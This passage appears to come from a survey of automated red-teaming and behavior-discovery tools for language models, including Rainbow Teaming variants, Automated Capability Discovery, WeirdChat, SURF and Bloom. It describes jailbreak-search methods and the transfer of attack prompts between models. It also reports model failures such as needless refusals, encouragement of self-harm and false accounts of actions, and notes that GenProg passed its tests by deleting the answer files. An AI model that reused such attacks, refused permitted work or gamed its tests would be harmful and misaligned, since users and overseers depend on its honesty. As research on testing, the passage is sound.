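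Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran the same small search against four models and sorted the prompts by strategy, encoding (how the text was disguised) and length. The models had different weak points. Some disguised hypothetical framings worked against GPT-4o-mini, and some disguised direct requests worked against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only ambiguous answers.

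The profiles are tentative. The search filled 36 of its 216 cells, and its judge was a program that looked for stock refusal phrases. Mitra checked 50 answers by hand and estimated that the program was wrong about 12% of the time. Every prompt also contained the same placeholder instead of a specific harmful request, so an answer could count as a success without containing anything dangerous.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with real benchmark requests. The first version counted every answer that was not a refusal. A revision in November 2026 counts an answer only if an AI judge also finds it harmful. The table shows percentages averaged over three searches per model. Its last two rows use the stricter count.

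| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a refusal | 59.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 33.9 |
| Not a refusal, and harmful | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybercrime prompts only | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation prompts only | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |

Both counts put the models in the same order, but the looser count is two to three times as high. The difference was greater for copyright, where the first version reported 100% success against every generation and the revision reports 16% to 34%. Even the stricter count depends on a small judge model. When a larger model reviewed 46 answers that the small judge had labeled harmful, it agreed on 34 of them, but on only five of the ten that concerned copyright.

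Repeated searches can also give very different maps of the same model. In one of three searches against Gemma 4, 69% of the copyright prompts succeeded, but only 3% did in each of the other two. A team that ran only one search could have reported copyright as either a serious weakness or hardly a problem.

The archives also go out of date quickly. When Mitra replayed them against other generations of Gemma, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts produced harmful answers. Old prompts may still be useful for checking that a fix still works.

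### How attackers lose their variety

A grid reserves space for attacks that are not yet very successful. Reinforcement learning that rewards success alone does not, and Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the consequence. An attacker model trained against a small defender model, which was itself learning to refuse. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A program turned every attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, known as an embedding, and measured how far apart the attacks on the same request were. Tava divided the total by the figure for the untrained attacker:

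$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates. If the average distance on every request fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio would be 0.5.

After 24 updates, the ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, and the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the ratio had first risen, to 1.41 and 1.66, so someone who checked only the first few updates would have thought training was making the attacks more varied.

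To test whether the defender's training caused the narrowing by closing off one type of attack after another, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, kept the defender fixed. The attacks narrowed sooner. After 12 updates, the ratio was 0.50 against the fixed defender and 0.89 against one that kept learning. After 24 updates, both were a little above 0.5.

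Tava suspects that the reward made the attacks less varied. Late in the run with a learning defender, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, so training would make them more common, and the attacker had no incentive to try anything else. This explanation is plausible, but each condition was run only once, and none rewarded variety to test whether that would stop the narrowing.

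The same experiment casts some doubt on self-BLEU. As the attacks grew closer in meaning, the overlap between their three-word sequences hardly changed. Self-BLEU also counts shared word sequences, so a set of prompts could score as varied even if they all express one idea in different words.

Another way to keep variety is to group prompts by similarity instead of sorting them into fixed categories. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) proposed treating these groups like species in evolution. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) then compared ways to form the groups, using two measures of similarity and two grouping rules. One measure is based on embeddings, and the other on whether a language model classifies two prompts as implying each other. One rule gathers prompts around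 the best prompt in each group. The other links neighbors into chains, so two unrelated prompts can end up together if intermediate prompts connect them.

On a collection of 3,139 prompts, the chain rule with embeddings put fewer than 2% of the grouped prompts in a group about another topic. With the implication measure, it misplaced 81%, most of them in one enormous group.

Shelar and Desell ran ten searches with each combination of measure and rule. In all four combinations, the 50 highest-scoring prompts became less varied as the search went on. The number of groups was a poor guide to quality or variety, so it can mislead a reviewer as easily as the number of full cells can. One combination typically ended with 89 groups. Another typically ended with two but tied for the highest scores, and 34 of its 70 best ungrouped prompts were related to a single starting prompt.

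### Lists that people wrote

The main objection to using Rainbow Teaming to find unjudged behavior is that people defined both axes of its grid, so everything it finds belongs to a category someone had already thought of. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and Dang and colleagues list it for RainbowPlus.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and came to a similar view: "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery." To test whether the wording of a category matters, they also produced 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions and had a language model generate 22,500 attacks from them. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than instructions in between. Instructions with examples tended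 to do better, and those with a definition of the harm tended to do worse. Rainbow Teaming's mutator relies on examples that people wrote for each attack style, so if one column of the grid contains few successes, the target may be robust against that style, or the examples may be poor.

Published categories can also become less useful. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming practice, found that defense teams who know the categories in advance often strengthen a system against them, leaving red teams less to find in those categories. The remaining faults may then lie outside the grid.

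A grid of known categories is still useful, because people can name a category without checking a system for it. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy in 2025 but no release test that tracked it. A grid with a row for flattery, and a judge that checked for it, could well have exposed the problem before users did. Similarly, someone can list fraud and misspellings without knowing whether a chatbot will help with fraud when the request is full of misspellings. *CART* (2026) uses a grid of risks and model capabilities partly to show which combinations nobody has tested. This is useful because a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

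This defense works for behavior that an existing rule covers. It does not help with the goblins, and adding a row to the grid would not be enough to find them, because the judge only compares how unsafe the answers are. An odd but harmless answer loses that comparison, and the program discards it. People also disagree about whether it is less safe for an agent to report its operator to the police or to stay silent. The judge would have to choose one, and its choice would determine what fills the cell.

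Speciation removes the fixed categories but not this difficulty. Shelar and Desell started with 50 prompts from existing collections of harmful requests and used a moderation tool to score the answers. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest discovering categories automatically, and later methods use a model to invent the tests.

### The archive as a hazard

A successful search produces prompts that make chatbots misbehave, and some of them also work on models the search never tested. In the Rainbow Teaming experiments, prompts were on average half as successful against other models as against their original target. Of the prompts from the Llama 3 search, 66% worked on GPT-4o, meaning that at least one of four attempts drew an unsafe answer.

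Samvelyan and colleagues argue that their method is unattractive to criminals because it needs a lot of computing power and is unlikely to produce a prompt for one particular purpose. RainbowPlus weakens both arguments, because it ran on a single graphics processor, took about an hour and a half on average in the HarmBench tests, and targeted specific requests. Dang and colleagues released their code so that others could use it to make models safer.

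Other researchers publish less. According to Feffer and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming withheld its instructions to guard against misuse. Tava published only numerical summaries, not the attacks, the answers or the trained models. Withholding this material protects the public, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the answers were really harmful or the attacks really different. Automatic measures have proved unreliable on both points.

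A developer could let a few outside reviewers read a random sample under supervision. If a fifth of an archive's supposed successes were false alarms, as with the cybersecurity prompts for the larger models, a sample of 30 would contain about six. Reading the sample would take half an hour at a minute per prompt.

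## Automated Capability Discovery: a model that invents the tests

Rainbow Teaming's grid could hold only the kinds of attack that people had already listed. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces a method that needs no such list. In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), one language model invents tests for another, and a model also decides which tests are different enough to keep. The aim is to find abilities and failures that benchmark writers would not think to test for.

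### How a test gets into the archive

A test in ACD is a short Python program, which Lu and colleagues call a task family. It contains the data for two versions of a task, the instructions for the subject (the model under test), and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The function can compare the answer with a known solution or, for something like a short story, use GPT-4o to check whether the answer meets the instructions.

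One family that ACD kept gives the subject a starting number and a series of operations. In one version, the subject starts from 5, adds 3, multiplies by 2, subtracts 4 and reports the final value. The archive begins with trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!", and each new family then goes through four steps:

1. The proposing model receives one earlier family in full and summaries of several others. Its prompt asks for a new family that could reveal surprising abilities or failures.
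2. The program tries the new tasks on the subject and returns the results to the proposing model, which has up to five rounds to correct the code, clarify the instructions or adjust the difficulty.
3. The program uses embeddings to find the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o compares the new family with these neighbors and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If not, the program discards it.
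4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning step by step, and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time. The result goes into the archive with the family, so the archive records failures as well as successes.

Unlike novelty search, ACD has no formula for novelty. The embeddings only select the neighbors, and GPT-4o decides whether, for example, a sum with four operations is new compared with one that has three. Its prompt suggests factors to consider, such as subject area and difficulty, but sets no rule for weighing them. The search can therefore keep a task for a difference that nobody defined beforehand, but nobody can predict which tasks it will discard.

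### What GPT-4o found in GPT-4o

In the main run, GPT-4o was both the proposing model and the subject. From 5,000 proposals, ACD kept 1,330 families, which a clustering program sorted into 25 groups. GPT-4o passed every family in the groups for legal texts, recipes and emotional dialogue, but only 55% of the families in advanced mathematics. The whole run cost $450, or about $0.34 for each family that ACD kept. Lu and colleagues report a cost of about $0.10 per task, but this counts every proposal as a task.

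The three-step sum was one of the surprising failures. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Few benchmark writers in 2024 would have thought such a sum worth including. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the mistake matters mainly as an example of what the search can find.

Another highlighted failure is debatable. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each one, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It did not replace "Dog", but by the third step the sentence no longer contained a lowercase "dog".

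Among the successes, Lu and colleagues describe a new 17-clue variant of "Einstein's riddle" that they could not find online. GPT-4o worked out who drinks water and who owns the zebra. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues and appears to be the classic zebra puzzle, which has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the solution.

The researchers also praise GPT-4o's spatial reasoning about an object drawn from three sides. The front and side views both show a rectangle with a triangle on top, which suggests a block with a pointed roof, and the two views give different heights. GPT-4o called the object a square pyramid, and ACD recorded a success. The researchers missed these problems in examples they had picked by hand, so a reviewer working quickly through 1,330 families would probably miss similar ones.

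### Whether people agreed with the scores

Lu and colleagues paid people who had experience with chatbots to check the tasks and the scoring. Each participant saw a task and GPT-4o's answer, and had up to two minutes to judge them. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers agreed with the automatic ones with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two shares:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

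Precision, $P$, is the share of answers passed by the judge that people also passed. Recall, $R$, is the share of answers passed by people that the judge also passed. Suppose the judge passes 100 answers, and people pass 80 of those plus 10 that the judge failed. Precision is then 0.80, recall is 0.89, and F1 is 0.84.

F1 doesn't count the bad answers that a judge correctly fails, so a lenient judge can score well when most answers are good. If people thought 80% of the answers were correct, a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of 0.89. An appendix describes the F1 graphs as "class-balanced", which suggests that the researchers allowed for this.

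The automatic scores agreed with people less often on tasks that people rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, the share of answers that people accepted fell steeply, but the automatic pass rate hardly changed. Some of the disagreements may be participants' mistakes, since two minutes is not long for a very difficult problem. Still, the automatic scores are least reliable on very difficult tasks, where a reviewer would most want to depend on them.

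### Thoroughness or habit

ACD was still finding new families when the main run ended. At that point, GPT-4o judged about 20% of proposals to be interestingly new, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run.

Lu and colleagues also ran the search three times from different random starts and found that the collections covered similar kinds of task. They take this as evidence that ACD produces a stable "capability signature" of a model. However, each of these runs had only 500 proposals, and the main run kept finding new families long after its first 500, so the three runs stopped before they had found everything. Their results were probably similar because GPT-4o tends to propose the same kinds of task first.

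The other experiments support this explanation:

| Proposing model | Subject | Families kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Replacing the subject with Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, left the broad themes about the same, but ACD found new failures. On one logic puzzle, Llama repeated the same two deductions until it ran out of space. Replacing the proposing model changed the themes much more. With GPT-4o again as the subject, Sonnet 3.5 suggested tests involving languages for alien species and designs based on synesthesia. That a different proposing model found so much that was new suggests GPT-4o's own search was not thorough.

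Nine of Sonnet's 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, and they contain 633 families, on subjects from quantum-inspired music to quantum-inspired storytelling. This looks more like a habit of Sonnet's, similar to ChatGPT's goblins, than a discovery about GPT-4o. GPT-4o was again the novelty filter, and it kept accepting quantum tasks as interestingly new, though a person might have started rejecting them after the first fifty.

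Lu and colleagues recommend using several models to propose tests. That should widen the search, but language models may share some blind spots. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models for interesting competition mathematics problems. When the 360 resulting problems were mapped by their embeddings, they mostly clustered apart from problems written by people.

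ACD's format also limits what it can find. Each test is a single exchange that the subject passes or fails, and none of the 25 cluster names in the main run refers to flattery or pressure from a user. The proposing model could write a test for flattery, but if it never came up with one, a reviewer couldn't tell that from the archive. The goblins would have been even harder to find, because a correct explanation of gravity that included a goblin would pass.

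An independent list of abilities could expose some of these gaps. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides the abilities of language models into 91 subskills. It maps existing studies onto them and shows that a domain can look well covered when most of the work concerns one subskill. After a search, someone could sort ACD's families into such a list and look for empty entries. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) makes the list before testing begins. A model divides a domain into capabilities, and the program uses the results so far to choose which to test next. This reduces the number of tests needed, but the list still comes from a model.

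### The summary that people read

After a run, the proposing model writes a "Capability Report". For each cluster, it picks up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures, explains what they show, and describes the subject's strengths and weaknesses. It then combines these analyses into an overview. The report on GPT-4o opens with the overview, followed by a section for each cluster with success rates and sample answers.

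With 25 clusters, the report can discuss at most 150 of the 1,330 families in detail. Its overview lists advanced mathematics, strategy games and proofs among GPT-4o's weaknesses. Someone who read only the overview would expect GPT-4o to struggle with hard mathematics, but not with a sum that a ten-year-old could do. The overview is also misleading about proofs, because GPT-4o passed 90% of the families in that cluster.

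Errors from earlier steps also carry over into the summary. If the judge wrongly passes an answer, the summary counts it as a success and may present it as a strength. In the main run, GPT-4o wrote the tests, took them, judged the answers that a program could not check, and then summarized its own results, so the same misunderstanding could go unnoticed at every stage.

Choosing the examples is difficult. Lu and colleagues first asked the survey participants which results surprised them, but the participants marked about 37% of the tasks, which would leave almost 500 in an archive of this size. The researchers then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that surprised the researchers. They selected the examples for their paper by hand, though the automatic reports still rely on a model's choices. They recommend using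 ACD alongside existing tests and having people check some of the results.

One person might be able to read all 1,330 families. At the survey participants' average pace of just under a minute per task, this would take about 21 hours. A summary could then help a reviewer decide where to begin.

### What people and models find interesting

ACD assumes that a model will keep roughly the tasks people would want to see. The survey did not test this, because participants saw only tasks that had passed the filter, one at a time. Researchers could test it directly by showing people a mix of accepted and rejected proposals, each beside its nearest neighbors, and asking which were worth keeping.

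The study by Mishra and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They had 63 people and 12 language models rate mathematics problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings tracked people's quite well, accounting for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's averages, depending on the model. For comparison, the average ratings from one half of the human group accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's.

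Agreement was weaker on the spread of ratings, because people differed a lot about the same problem while most models gave similar ratings each time. Making one half of the human ratings for a problem match the other half would take an average shift of 9.5 points per rating, compared with 21.2 points to make GPT-5's ratings match the human ones. A filter of this kind might represent the average person but remove tasks that a minority would have wanted to see. Pooled ratings from four models matched the human spread about as well as one half of the people matched the other, so a panel of filters might keep more of what different reviewers care about.

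Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, also came close to equating interest with difficulty. Difficulty accounted for at least 90% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. A filter with this tendency could easily throw out the three-step sum, which was worth showing to people because GPT-4o got it wrong even though it was easy.

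ACD's filter is applied only to tasks written by models, and the evidence that models can judge such tasks well is weaker. When another group of people rated how interesting they found mathematics problems written by models, even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with theirs, which could have been due to chance. This test was narrow, since it covered only mathematics and asked whether problems were interesting, not whether they were "interestingly new". Still, a model's agreement with people about problems written by people is a poor reason to trust its judgment of problems written by models.

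*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to having people check for novelty. It extends ACD's procedure for writing tasks and uses the tasks to evolve a varied collection of small language models. Three expert reviewers judged 45 of the tasks mixed with 49 from ordinary benchmarks, without knowing which were which.

The reviewers found 97.8% of the generated tasks correct. They rated 68.9% as unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10.2% of the benchmark tasks. This is good evidence that the method does more than copy existing tests, though a task can be unlike any benchmark and still repeat another task in the archive. The reviewers disagreed more about creativity. One found 21% of the generated tasks creative, and another found 69% creative. They seem to have judged different tasks, so some of the gap may come from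 the tasks. But if reviewers differ this much, no single filter can match what all of them want.

### Newer models

Lu and colleagues used models from 2024 and suggested testing the first reasoning models next. They also expected better models to be better at proposing tests. The work by Dai and colleagues comes closest to checking this expectation.

Dai and colleagues replaced their usual proposing model, Qwen2.5-72B, with the newer and larger Qwen3-235B and kept the same prompts and settings. The newer model produced 555 tasks, compared with more than 1,000 from the older one, because it often reached the length limit before finishing the code. The small models the process produced also did slightly worse on benchmarks. Dai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller supply of tasks and expect that new prompts and limits would fix it. That explanation is plausible. If it is right,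 a developer who upgrades the proposing model may have to tune the search again, and a smaller archive does not show that the subject model has fewer surprising behaviors left to find.

Their longer runs left it unclear when to stop. An embedding-based measure of variety rose more and more slowly, but the filter still accepted 71 tasks in a late round, similar to the number in earlier rounds. Dai and colleagues trust the filter because embeddings can place quite different tasks close together. But the filter could equally be accepting tasks that are too similar, as it seems to have done with Sonnet's quantum tasks. A reviewer could check by reading the 71 tasks beside their nearest neighbors, which would take a few hours at most at the survey's pace.

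## WeirdChat and the search for unexpected chatbot behavior

A pass-or-fail test cannot expose a reply that is correct but strange. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) instead looked for strange and harmful replies in ordinary conversation. Their catalog, which the nonprofit research group Transluce published in July 2026, contains more than 1,300 patterns of behavior and over 175,000 annotated transcripts. They come from six models whose weights anyone can download: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. Some patterns are mild, such as making up a name for the user, but in the most serious ones a model encourages people to harm themselves.

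### From one strange reply to a pattern

The researchers began with five kinds of problem: harm to the user, inappropriate or illicit behavior, false accounts of what the model has done, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. They looked only for behavior that a single user message could trigger.

They searched for such messages in two ways. One method uses access to the model's inner workings to evolve prompts toward a chosen behavior. The other writes and tests many prompts and needs only the model's replies. In both cases, an AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, answers a rubric of yes/no questions to decide whether a reply shows the behavior.

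A program then grouped similar prompts into patterns, and the researchers sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behavior occurs. The new samples matter because a prompt enters the collection after producing the behavior once, possibly by chance. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of replies and others appeared consistently. Someone who tried a 1% prompt a hundred times would still have a 37% chance of never seeing the behavior. The rates apply only to the prompts in the collection, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter these behaviors.

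In one of the oddest finds, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt described an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone is thrown overboard, and asked for a utilitarian analysis. The reply begins sensibly, by comparing the case to the trolley problem, so a grader who checked only the reasoning might have passed it. Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why the model switches languages. A change of language doesn't clearly belong to any of the five kinds of fault, so either someone wrote a rubric for it or a broader rubric caught it. Now that people know about the behavior, a simple program could check for it by comparing the language of each question with that of its answer.

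Finally, a language model ranked the entries by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, and each pattern received an Elo score, a rating best known from chess. The ranking helps reviewers with limited time, since reading one transcript per pattern would take about 22 hours at a minute each, and reading every transcript would take more than 2,900 hours. But surprising entries are not always dangerous, and a reviewer looking for behavior that nobody has judged would want the surprising ones first, even if they were harmless. A model may also be poor at predicting what surprises people, as Lu and colleagues found when they tried to automate the choice of examples for Automated Capability Discovery.

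### Ice on the skin

The first version of the self-harm judge classified advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. A person would see the mistake immediately, since putting ice on a sprain is ordinary first aid, but in a search, a small mistake like this can ruin the results.

Suppose a search tests 10,000 prompts. Ten of them draw replies that encourage self-harm, and 490 draw harmless advice about ice. A judge that accepts both kinds returns 500 finds, of which 98% are false alarms. Yet it has judged 95% of the 10,000 replies correctly, so it would look reliable in a check on a random sample. A search that evolves prompts would make the problem worse by building on the prompts that drew advice about ice. A similar gap in scoring let GenProg's programs get perfect scores by deleting the files of correct answers.

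Chowdhury and colleagues closed such gaps by repeating a process until the judge and a person agreed consistently. In each round, the person read transcripts that the search had found using a draft rubric and labeled whether each one showed the behavior. Where the judge disagreed, a language model revised the rubric to fit the person's labels.

This is a good use of people's time, because they read the cases the judge is most likely to have wrongly accepted. But it probably corrects false alarms better than omissions, because the search mostly returns replies that the judge accepts under the draft rubric. If a rubric wrongly required the user to have mentioned self-harm, the judge would reject a dangerous reply to an innocent question, and the reviewer might never see it. Adding a random sample of rejected replies to each round would help reviewers find such omissions.

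The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models tested, so it may miss the same problems in its own replies that it missed when writing them. Narrow yes/no questions reduce this risk because they leave the judge less to decide.

The people in this process also judged only whether a reply showed a behavior that the researchers had already chosen to look for. Nobody asked them whether anything else in the transcript bothered them.

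### Surprising because of where it appears

In one prompt in the catalog, a user who has spent three hours scrubbing kitchen tiles asks for the best grout cleaner. In one reply, Inkling recommended baking soda and hydrogen peroxide, then suggested "a slow, intimate session" together. Few people testing a chatbot for unwanted sexual advances would think to ask about cleaning grout.

Still, nobody needed to see this reply to decide that a chatbot shouldn't proposition people who ask about cleaning. The kind of fault was familiar, but it appeared in a surprising place. Most of the examples that Chowdhury and colleagues highlight are unjudged only in the sense that nobody had noticed them in these models. Finding them is still valuable, because a developer cannot fix a fault without knowing what triggers it. The grout prompt may also be less innocent than it looks, since the phrases "on my hands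 and knees" and "getting so dirty" read as though the search had drifted toward innuendo.

Three other tools differ in how much people have to specify before the search starts. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, which looks for a described behavior in places where it doesn't belong. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a described behavior occurs. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after a change, without requiring people to describe any fault.

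| Tool | What people supply | What it varies | What they get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | A behavior, and when it is out of place | Features of the prompt | The worst replies found |
| Bloom | A behavior | Scenarios and simulated conversations | How often and how strongly the behavior appears |
| Side-effect comparison | Two versions of a model and a collection of prompts | Which prompts the two versions answer | Descriptions of how the versions differ |

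### SURF: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect"

Chatbots learn different habits, such as refusing dangerous requests or writing code, from different collections of training examples. Murray and colleagues suspected that chatbots also pick up accidental cues about when to use each habit, and they built SURF to find the resulting mistakes.

SURF describes prompts by their attributes, such as "The query is about cars." It takes a large stock of these from the public training data of Tülu 3, an open model. A search then repeats four steps:

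1. The program draws up to five attributes, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
2. The target model answers, and an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all the rounds so far.
4. It gives more weight to attributes that appear in those prompts, so the next round draws them more often.

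The weight of an attribute $a$ is the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that have it:

$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. Suppose three stored prompts score 90, 80 and 40. The first two are yes/no questions, the first and third mention a law, and only the third is in Dutch. The weights are 170 for yes/no questions, 130 for mentioning a law and 40 for Dutch, so the next draw picks yes/no questions half the time and Dutch 12% of the time.

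A search lasts up to 20 rounds, and Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches side by side. This can generate 108,000 prompts for one behavior in one model, and they kept the top 75 replies. When they looked for refusals of harmless requests, 100% of these replies were real violations for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, compared with 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Needless mathematics was much rarer, at 0 to 24%. These percentages describe the worst replies from a long search, so 100% doesn't mean a model usually refuses. A low figure may also mean the search worked badly for that behavior, as the researchers note about mathematics.

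The search found some behaviors that few testers would have imagined. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as an amusing riddle. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine coding request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because the request looked like fraud.

Small changes in wording can hide such a fault. In 20 attempts at each version, Haiku rejected "Is 2+5=7?" every time, but never rejected "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Most of the failures SURF found depended less on exact wording. When the researchers reworded the best prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 replies to every version, average failure rates were generally still in the tens of percent. The failures became much less common, but did not disappear, when the Claude models received the detailed standing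 instructions that Anthropic publishes for them. Searching a model without those instructions may therefore overstate how often some users will see these failures.

Murray and colleagues built a companion tool that searches the training data for the cause of a failure. Tülu 3 sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data had about 250 examples that reject false claims about inventions, such as one answering a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had apparently learned to reject any claim phrased that way. In further training experiments, removing the examples or adding true claims in the same form reduced the problem. A reviewer who checked the 250 examples one by one could have approved them all, because the problem was the lack of similarly phrased true claims in the training data.

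### Bloom: measuring a behavior that has a name

SURF returns a few striking failures but doesn't measure how common they are, whereas Bloom is built for measurement. A researcher describes a behavior, and a language model called the auditor uses the description to write scenarios that might bring out that behavior. The auditor then plays the user in a conversation with the target model and simulates the results of any tools the target tries to use. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

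Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviors, one of which was encouraging a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each pair of model and behavior, a total of 19,200, and say that the four tests took only a few days to design and generate. Before that, they had repeatedly read transcripts and corrected the judge's mistakes, much as Chowdhury and colleagues did with their rubrics. In a final check on 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with scores given by people. That is strong agreement, but the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviors, so each behavior had only three or four.

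Bloom also distinguished nine out of ten models with planted quirks from ordinary ones. The exception was the model altered to promote itself, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The researchers had not set out to learn this, but Bloom could show it only because someone had put self-promotion on the list of behaviors to test.

The results depend heavily on the auditor. With GPT-5 as the auditor, a quirk that made a model increasingly peppy raised its score by about one point, compared with about six points for the other auditors. Bloom also does not adapt to the model it is testing. *BLOOM-WILT* extends the tool to address this by revising the auditor's strategy after each round and steering the target's word choices toward the behavior. The extension found more of the behavior than Bloom did in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, though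 only on small models. The paper acknowledges that neither version can test a scenario that the auditor cannot generate.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers often change a model for one purpose and affect something else. Pope and colleagues search for such side effects without deciding beforehand what to look for. They sort prompts into groups by subject and give the same prompts to the model before and after the change. Within a group, a language model reads 20 answers from each version and writes a hypothesis about how they differ.

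A second model then tests the hypothesis on new answers. It receives one answer at a time, with no label showing which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The test's result, called the AUC, is how often a random answer from the original scores higher than a random answer from the changed version. If two answers from the original score 80 and 60, and two from the changed version score 70 and 20, the original's answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A statistical correction limits the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false to 5%.

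In a trial with a known answer, the method recovered all 36 personas that the researchers had added by instruction. They then applied it to three real changes to models: training on another model's written reasoning, editing ten facts directly in the weights, and trying to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements of opinion or personality (135 hypotheses) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
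|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edited facts had the strangest effects. One edit taught the model that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. Afterward the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that measured only whether the model would answer yes or no had shown almost no change. This finding is unexpected in a stronger sense than the sexual advance about grout, because nobody would have written a rubric for unprompted references to Albania.

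Each hypothesis cost about nine cents, or roughly $18 for the 200 that covered one change. The results are quick to read because a model summarizes the accepted hypotheses by theme and a program picks at most eight representative ones, the most the researchers would ask a person to read. The hypotheses can be hard to interpret because many combine several differences in one long description. A description that passes the test helps to tell the versions apart, but parts of it may still be wrong.

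The results also depend on the prompts. If the researchers had used only the statements of opinion and personality, they would have concluded that forgetting Harry Potter had no side effects. On the sentence openings, the changed model left blanks or got facts wrong slightly more often than the original.

### Which tool would have caught the goblins?

The creature metaphors in OpenAI's models are a good test because people noticed them only after release. OpenAI first counted them in November 2025 and did not find the numbers especially alarming. It traced the cause only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. Finding the cause a few months earlier could have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex immediately noticed the mentions of goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. According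 to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, outsiders then found the instruction, which also banned mentions of raccoons and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

WeirdChat's five kinds of fault would probably not have covered a goblin in an otherwise good answer. SURF could have found the habit if someone had described it, or perhaps with a broad rubric such as "uses imagery that doesn't suit the subject". Even then, the judge would have had to flag a single goblin. Bloom also needs a description. *BLOOM-WILT* included "goblin fixation" among its test behaviors, but only after OpenAI had named the problem. In one transcript, a small Llama model compared the browning of food to the social life of a goblin tribe. The method had steered the model toward goblins, so the reply does not show that the model has the habit without steering.

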